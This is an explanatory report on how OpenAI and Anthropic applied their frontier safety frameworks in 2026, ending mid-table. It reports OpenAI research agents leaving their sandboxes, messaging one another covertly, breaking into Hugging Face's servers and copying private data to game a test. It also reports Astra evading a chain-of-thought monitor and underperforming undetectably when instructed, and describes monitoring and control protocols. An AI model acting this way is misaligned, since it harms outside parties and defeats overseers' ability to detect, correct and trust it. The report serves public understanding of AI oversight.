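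OpenAI gives its chief executive more control over the framework. The chief executive or a designee appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair for one-year terms, can act without the group, and makes the final decision on amendments. The main check is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent and can reverse decisions or halt releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. The OpenAI Foundation has announced that Paul Christiano, who worked on testing frontier models for the US government, will join the committee.

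This is stronger evidence of a working veto than Anthropic or Google DeepMind has provided, though the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why. Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff to oversee the company.

If Google DeepMind wanted to raise a threshold or release a model past one, outsiders wouldn't know whose approval it needed.

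## OpenAI's pause over Astra, August 2026

The first real case under OpenAI's rule for its Critical level arose in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Over the following weeks, it held back some training, continued with the rest, and built many of the protections that its framework required at that level. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, and two days later it released the model.

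The best-known pause of that summer, a two-week stop to some of OpenAI's main training, was instead a response to other OpenAI models breaking into an outside company's systems in July.

### The Hugging Face incident

The outside company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. Each running copy of a model, or agent, had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. OpenAI wanted to see what the models could do, so it had left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products.

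An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's released models, caused most of the damage. Its agents exploited a shared service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Starting on 10 July, they broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for a way to pass the test, and obtained credentials and limited private data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The break-in didn't improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring also checked how they had found it.

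OpenAI had a warning in late May, more than six weeks before the breach, when one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. Staff rebuilt the shared service and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's security alarms did not go off until 19 July, eight days after agents had first run their own code on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion.

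OpenAI also had automated monitors that might have stopped the agents. It was already using them to read many models' chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts, but did not run them on these tests. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but that may be optimistic because the company improved its monitoring with hindsight.

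METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved. The agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring accept it. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Those dates exclude the warnings in May and most of the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network.

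OpenAI had not rated any of its models Critical when the incident happened. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, also took part and copied some private test data to a public page. The framework required safeguards at that level only for release. The incident shows that a developer's own tests can harm outsiders before the model reaches the level at which internal safeguards become compulsory. It doesn't prove that the Critical threshold was too high, because the damage was far below what OpenAI counts as severe harm.

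### Work stopped and work continued

OpenAI halted several kinds of work at different times and for different reasons. Most of the halted work involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives the fullest account of the pause, and later posts describe the restart.

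| Work | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the incident | Some fairly quickly, with tighter limits; the rest case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some Astra training | After the incident | After two weeks |
| Internal Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | 7 August | As each piece of work met the requirements; much was still on hold on 18 August |
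| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | By 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | By 1 September | Still on hold on 1 September |

After the two-week pause, smaller training runs and tests continued under stricter controls. Before scaling up again, OpenAI used them partly to check its safeguards and gather evidence on how its models behaved. It moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first.

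The announcements don't include a start date for the hold on the largest run. If it started on 20 July, the day OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, it lasted 39 days. This was the longest hold on a major run, and because the run was for future versions of Astra, it delayed the next model more than the one OpenAI released in September.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. It later said more specifically that it had used the two-week pause after the incident to make its training systems more secure. The Critical threshold therefore explains the restrictions on Astra from 7 August, but probably not the two-week pause.

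### Evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's framework gives two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity:

- Without human intervention, the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, and turn them into working exploits.
- Given only a general goal, the model can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

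*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a few days of tests and expert assessments led OpenAI to conclude on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule this out. The company published the news the next day.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. This test gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and information on how the developers fixed them. The model gets full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts produces a complete exploit.

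That score is less informative than it looks. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that Astra may have learned about some of the flaws in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published one and used that. ExploitBench also uses known flaws, whereas the Critical threshold concerns unknown ones.

OpenAI therefore built a second version with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took full control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while producing far less text. It also found and used two unreported flaws, which OpenAI is disclosing to the program's maintainers.

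The expert assessments came closest to meeting the definition. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. It also found several flaws in a well-defended operating system that together gave an ordinary user full control. Irregular, an outside firm, also tested the model's cyber abilities.

These results are strong evidence of dangerous ability, but they don't settle whether Astra met the definition exactly. A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and OpenAI gives no number. As with the biology thresholds of 2025, test scores alone were not enough, and OpenAI had to use its judgement. It decided against its own commercial interest, at least in the short term.

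### Safeguards, costs and test results

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two dangers that the safeguards had to address: people might use Astra for attacks, or Astra might take harmful actions that nobody asked for. Only the second caused the July incident, and that danger arises during development as well as after release.

For work inside the company, OpenAI isolated tests more strictly from the internet and from other systems, encrypted saved copies of Astra, and began testing the behaviour of new versions before staff could use them. It also extended monitoring, so automated detectors now check the model's internal activity as it generates each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected, as a precaution, to stop the work unless they can show within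 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Monitoring requires extra computation equal to roughly 20% of what the models use while being monitored. Constantin described this as a fifth of the machine, but the figure doesn't cover all of OpenAI's computing and varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Since 7 August, it has also required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. The company said the wider security work had brought great cost and delays to its research, but gave no figures.

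To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, added filters and more closely monitored accounts it considered risky. It compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in its tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused cyber requests designed to get around its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems when given very hard hacking tasks | 56% of tests | No attempts |
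| Serious warnings about its behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

A refusal rate of 91.5% would be weak protection by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI relies on filters and account monitoring to catch much of what the model doesn't refuse, so the rate measures only one of several safeguards.

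OpenAI based the test in the second row on the July incident, using the hardest tasks from the original test and planting tempting targets nearby. But it had also trained its new models to avoid the kinds of behaviour that led to the incident, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to explain how the test related to training, and added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Models can also behave better when they recognise a test.

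### A margin built after the warning

OpenAI's 2025 framework set the Critical threshold but did not settle what protection would be adequate there. In August 2026 the company had to define, build and test much of that protection when the model already existed.

OpenAI could have started earlier. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, six months before the warning about Astra. High could have served as an alert threshold for Critical, giving OpenAI six months to prepare. OpenAI did use that time to strengthen its defences against misuse with each new model. But it did much less to contain what a model might do by itself inside the company's own systems, where most of the new work was needed.

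By 6 August, OpenAI had already spent 17 days securing its research systems because of the July accident, independently of Astra's test results. Even so, some work on Astra probably ran without the protections that Critical requires, though nobody knows on which day the model crossed the threshold. OpenAI was already training Astra in July, and it extended monitoring to all of the model's tool use only after seeing the worrying test results.

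There is a good case that the rule worked anyway. OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence, the day after deciding that it could not rule out danger and 25 days before it said the threshold had been met. The warning proved correct, so a developer that waited for firmer evidence would have spent those 25 days working on a Critical model under weaker controls. Chief executive Sam Altman defended the slowdown by writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company had also announced its first High-level biology safeguards as a precaution in 2025, though it had spent more than a year preparing them.

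A pause can also replace the part of a margin that allows for growth while safeguards are installed, as in Anthropic's 2023 policy. That part would have been small in OpenAI's case, because at Anthropic's old estimate of 35x growth a year, effective compute rises only about 1.3x in four weeks. But a pause in training could not stop Astra, which already existed, from finding unknown flaws. The immediate danger depended on how OpenAI used and guarded the copies it had, so the restrictions of 7 August mattered more to that danger than the hold on the largest run.

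The order of events also spared OpenAI a harder test of its promise to halt development at Critical. It restarted the largest run on 28 August and announced four days later that Astra had reached Critical. The new security requirements were already in place by then, so the formal finding didn't stop any work. On a strict reading of the precautionary principle, "cannot rule out" should have halted all development of Astra on 7 August, but OpenAI let work continue wherever it met the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the framework as requiring the company to slow development, while Fortune describes it as a commitment to pause.

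OpenAI's approach is defensible, because the company needed some training runs to find out whether its safeguards worked. But it published no test result or security standard that would have kept the largest run on hold, so outsiders could not check whether the restart came too soon. Its leadership had the final say, subject to the board's safety committee.

### The release and outside testers

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue access programme. Other users got a more restricted version, and OpenAI warned them that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI judged that these measures reduced the risk of severe harm enough to meet its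 framework.

The most serious doubt about that judgement comes from OpenAI's own tests. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, the company acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers instructed Astra to attack a planted target, and a monitor with access only to its chain of thought caught every successful attack. When they also told Astra that such a monitor was in use, the monitor caught substantially fewer, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. Astra wrote no reasoning in some of these attacks. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions still caught every one.

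Testers told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The chain-of-thought monitor recognised nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to underperform in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it would underperform without being told to. But a developer that cannot detect deliberate failure has less reason to trust a low score as evidence that a model is below a capability threshold, and needs a larger safety margin to allow for abilities the test missed.

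The UK's AI Security Institute found the same trend. It estimated that Astra, without writing down any reasoning, could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before. When told what its chain of thought should contain, Astra complied 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but had not tested whether it could do so. The institute had little time and could not complete its tests of how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent, which was the situation in the July incident.

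SecureBio tested Astra's knowledge of biology. Astra scored 57.8% on virology troubleshooting, the highest score SecureBio had recorded, but showed little or no improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on two other tests. OpenAI continued to treat Astra as High in biology as a precaution.

These findings don't prove that the release was a mistake. Astra stayed within limits better than its predecessor in every relevant comparison OpenAI published, and the monitors that watch its actions were more reliable than those that read only its reasoning. Defenders also gained a tool for finding flaws before attackers did, and OpenAI expected other developers' models, including freely downloadable ones, to reach similar abilities soon. But monitoring was one of the main safeguards OpenAI had built since July, and the outside testers ran out of time to determine how well it worked. Waiting another few weeks would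 have cost OpenAI some revenue but let the institute finish.

Much of the public criticism that summer was about the Hugging Face incident. CyberScoop reported that fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details and that Alabama's issued a subpoena. In *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a reviewer on LessWrong complained that the company's technical report quoted almost none of the agents' reasoning and none of the employees' reasoning, and that OpenAI treated the problem as more ordinary than it was.

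The Financial Times reported in August that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed.

### The promised new framework

On 18 August, OpenAI said that it needed to go beyond its Preparedness Framework and would revise it to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dates from 2023, when the Critical level was still hypothetical. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 does not fill this gap, because OpenAI said there that it would keep developing the older framework as well.

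OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, gave the clearest sign of what might replace the old rules. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI called that an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

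Such a requirement would apply whether or not a model had crossed a threshold. It could therefore have covered the research model that broke into Hugging Face, which the Critical rule did not. It would also depend less on measuring capability accurately, which is an advantage if models can hide their capabilities. But a developer can write a persuasive document for almost any run it wants to continue, so much would depend on who reviewed the document and whether they could reject it.

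OpenAI does not seem to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. Its list of *Safety* publications from 7 October to 9 November contains an updated guide to model behaviour, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, and safety information on newer models, but no revised framework. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its practices from training to release. Meanwhile, OpenAI has continued to release models, including GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work that came out in November.

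## Anthropic's AI research threshold, declared met on forecasts

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it acknowledged that showing its models were below its AI research threshold had become more difficult and more subjective. Nine months later, it declared a rewritten version of the threshold met because of what it expected from its unfinished models.

The threshold for Opus 4.6 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The model did so well on most tests of autonomous work that Anthropic could no longer use them to show it was safely below that level. Anthropic's case therefore relied on a survey of its own staff, as METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes.

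In its May summary, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The survey was small, its answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report since the release that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Anthropic did not have all of that evidence when it made its decision.

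The next large step up in ability, Claude Mythos Preview, beat the best human results on all of Anthropic's automated research tasks. *Section 2*, part of an online summary of the model's system card, reports, for example, that Mythos Preview made one piece of code run 399 times faster, compared with 190 times for Opus 4.6. Anthropic still judged the threshold unmet, with less confidence than for any earlier model. It attributed the unusually large gain in ability to discoveries by its human researchers.

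### Replacement or acceleration

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains the current definition. It covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security, such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI itself. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, where it expects models to be strongest and finds progress easiest to measure. It will consider the threshold met in either of two situations:

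- Replacement: its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- Acceleration: it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research.

To meet the acceleration test, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. More staff or computing power cannot be the main explanation, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

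The July revision added that last condition, which excludes an important case. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research just as research becomes twice as hard, so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the trend might continue. The company wants to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate, and it admits that this has been difficult to define. In the excluded case, half of a company's progress would still come from AI that it might not fully understand. Anthropic addresses that danger under the policy's separate threshold for sabotage.

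### How 9x becomes 81x

The policy gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. Suppose a developer uses 3x more training compute each year and its algorithms become 3x more efficient. Its effective compute then grows 3 × 3 = 9x a year. At double the rate, two years of growth happen in one, so effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81x a year.

Doubling researchers' productivity achieves much less, because better research improves the algorithms but does not make chips arrive sooner. If training computation still grows 3x, the algorithms have to provide the remaining 27x (3 × 3 × 3), which is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

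Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI assistance doesn't supply it. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power fixed, tripling the speed takes nine times the labour. Applied to the policy's example, the model gives these figures:

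| Researchers' productivity | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Overall rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3x | 9x | 1.0 |
| 2x | 4.7x | 14x | 1.2 |
| 4x | 9x | 27x | 1.5 |
| 9x | 27x | 81x | 2.0 |

Even ninefold may be too low, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, guesses that researchers would now have to be about ten times as productive to sustain a doubled rate, but calls the figure very uncertain.

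Anthropic's own productivity figures have risen quickly. It estimated a gain of about 4x from Mythos Preview but, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, from the same online summary, noted that this would not double the rate of progress. The table gives 1.5. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned whether the gain was real. Taken literally, 4x would mean AI helped as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, which the post considered very unlikely. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day, but said this almost certainly overstated the true gain. By October, staff votes in informal emoji polls averaged about 12x. Cotra points out that this is close to the tenfold estimate, but such polls are weak support for it.

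Anthropic regards a doubled rate as a potential early warning rather than as the danger itself. It worries most about self-reinforcing progress that multiplies effective compute by between a thousand and ten billion within a year, according to passages of its August 2026 risk report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*. If progress normally runs at 9x a year, a doubled rate is 81x, which leaves some margin before 1,000x. But at the 35x a year that Anthropic estimated in 2024, a doubled rate is about 1,200x, which is already in the danger range. The policy gives 9x only as an illustration, so the size of the safety margin depends on a baseline that the policy doesn't state.

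### The August risk report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report in mid-August, covering the models it had on 15 July. The report concluded that the risk from automated research was low and that the threshold had not been met, though with less confidence than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quoted the company as saying Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its production software. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic would keep its most capable model, known only as Model 2, for internal use, but was not slowing development broadly.

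Anthropic used CoBench to judge whether models could replace its researchers. The benchmark consists of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and a model has to find the underlying cause of each one. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of the problems, Mythos Preview on 54.8%, and Mythos 5 on 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos Preview's score somewhat understates its ability, because Anthropic had removed the problems that model could solve reliably.

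A model might replace some people even if it is 22 points short of replacing everyone. Mowshowitz notes that a substantial number of engineers thought models could fully replace junior employees within several months. Under the policy that applied until February, automating entry-level research would have crossed the threshold by itself.

Anthropic's evidence on acceleration was closer to the threshold. In its public report, Anthropic estimated the speedup at less than a factor of two. It attributed the faster progress of 2025 mainly to causes other than AI, but considered AI a key factor in sustaining that pace since then. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this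 factor of 2 overall".

Similar uncertainty was enough to trigger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but a plausible crossing of the AI research threshold has no effect until Anthropic determines that the threshold has been met.

### METR's assessment

METR published two documents about Anthropic on 5 November. One reviewed the automated-research section of the August report, and the other was a wider study of how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

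Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's unusually good access. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and METR did not ask to test unreleased models itself. By contrast, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report for METR, was based only on that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

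METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration. From figures in the private version, it calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. In the policy's example, that means growth of 76x a year, compared with 81x for a speedup of 2. The public report's "less than a factor of 2" was accurate but gave readers little idea how close the company was to the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards the view that the company had not crossed it in July.

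The wider study compared progress up to October 2026 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The last column below shows what each estimate would mean in the policy's 9x example, assuming that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute.

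| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period | Yearly growth if the earlier rate was 9x |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9x | 65x |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5x to 2.8x | 27x to 470x |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x | 11x to 585x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x | 22x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x; 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising | 81x; 17x to 729x |

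This measurement is too imprecise to establish whether a company has passed a threshold set at exactly two. The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty because it accounts only for errors in the models' scores, not for the choice of models. Including unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. However, Anthropic had progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later speedup. METR's overall judgement, which not everyone on the team shared, also rests on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

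METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation for the acceleration. It believed that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One reason staff gave was that they used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Anthropic's staff disagreed on AI's share, but the policy requires only that a substantial contribution from automation be plausible, and METR's guess of 80% is well beyond that.

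METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including its forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The argument about helping competitors has some force, since publishing the details could speed up the process that worries everyone involved. But it applies better to research methods than to a forecast of the overall rate of progress, which competitors could not copy.

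### Three filings in fifteen days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and disclosed its change of view in documents for investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions. The first, on 26 October, warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. On 2 November, the company added that this had already occurred.

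The 2 November version also warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, based on its internal estimates and expectations for future models. Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) adds that Anthropic had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering a policy change to preserve human control.

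On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It removed the sentence saying it had not designated any current model, and said it was still assessing the data and the implications. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

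A day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card that appears to contradict the filing. The card says that Anthropic does not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model does not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. METR (2026) had tested an early version and recorded its views on 23 September. It found the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

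The two statements are compatible because the card is about one model, while the acceleration test is about how quickly a whole company's models improve. A company can pass the test without having a model that could replace anyone. Suppose Mythos 5.2 cannot do a senior researcher's job but lets each researcher try ten times as many ideas. Its successors might then arrive twice as fast. The wording "observe or expect" lets Anthropic act on that prospect before the successors exist.

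There is good reason to allow this, because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after developers have built the better models. According to the filing, much of Anthropic's evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, as METR thinks plausible, its determination came 118 days late. At 81x a year, effective compute grows about fourfold in that time, enough to have required a new round of tests under the company's 2023 policy.

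One drawback of acting on a forecast is that outsiders can't check it, whereas METR could examine acceleration that had already appeared in Anthropic's data. The filing doesn't identify any future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic forecasts. Anthropic could publish a range for each without revealing much about its methods, and others could then judge in a year whether the forecast had been too cautious or not cautious enough.

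### What the determination triggers

The determination triggers the measures that Anthropic's own plan lists for this threshold: security projects, logging of critical development work, tests of models' behaviour, a stronger internal search for ways around its safeguards, and externally reviewed Risk Reports. The plan calls for Anthropic to use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. The behaviour tests include examining the models' internal workings.

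The policy sets no deadline for any of these measures except the reports. But in its August report, Anthropic said it planned to complete them by the time models reached the threshold. If the determination counts as reaching the threshold, any unfinished measure is already late. The next Risk Report, due under the policy's schedule by about mid-February 2027, should show the company's progress.

The determination does not require Anthropic to stop or slow training, withhold a model, restrict internal use or protect its weights against state-level attackers. The policy also does not list the pause on general releases in November among its measures.

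The policy's wording leaves unclear whether some duties apply yet. The policy requires a full outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the AI research threshold. Anthropic has declared the threshold met without saying that any existing model has crossed it. On a literal reading, there may be no highly capable model yet, so the review would not yet be required. A reader could also argue that meeting the threshold by either route should be enough, since the policy says the threshold is meant to reflect the definition. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides such questions.

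The promises to delay work in certain competitive situations use the same definition, but one of them also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so a forecast about future models could satisfy that part of its condition. The condition also requires Anthropic to have clear evidence that no competitor is about to produce such a model, and the determination provides none.

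Declaring the threshold met no longer risks forcing a pause, which may have made the November determination easier. A share offering also gives a company reasons to disclose rapid acceleration, since investors can sue over risks it hides and the acceleration is evidence of a technical lead. It is more useful for a company to forecast honestly than to deny reluctantly that it has reached a threshold. But Anthropic describes this threshold as an early warning, which helps only if somebody acts on it, and most of the listed measures would make development easier to monitor without slowing it.

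### Reactions

On 6 November, four days before the determination, Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. She called METR's study the most important new evidence on AI risk in a couple of years. She worries that the process compounds, because more capable models speed up researchers further, who then build the next models sooner. A simple extrapolation would predict superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. That extrapolation assumes no new bottleneck appears, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

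The blogger Mowshowitz was less surprised by the findings than by how many people were surprised. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, and that an Anthropic system card six weeks earlier had put it at 1.5x or more. Mowshowitz supported a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. This would address the objection that publishing the evidence helps competitors, as long as lawmakers kept it confidential.

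The harshest criticism came from the Future of Life Institute on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In a statement, the institute condemned the company for racing towards recursive self-improvement and called for limits on Anthropic's political influence. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news summary, lists the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman among the signatories, along with co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was their competitive advantage.

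Techkoll reports no reply from Anthropic, but the company had already described the acceleration as a risk in its public filings and warned that people might lose the ability to understand and control parts of its work. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei had also urged the whole industry on 12 September to improve its models more slowly. These statements weaken the charge that Anthropic hid its concerns from investors, but they do not address the complaint that it kept accelerating while asking everyone to slow down.

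## Anthropic's pause on general releases, November 2026

On 30 November 2026, twenty days after Anthropic declared that its AI research threshold had been met, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. He also announced delays to training and internal use. Anthropic's policy did not require these measures, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes them as voluntary "first steps" towards rules that he wants lawmakers to impose on every frontier developer.

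### Four separate delays

News reports led with different parts of the announcement. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported a delay to training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause on releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) combined the two into a six-week delay to one model's release. But the release pause has no stated length. The six weeks apply to the training of a later model, as the paragraph quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shows.

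| Activity | What Anthropic did | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|
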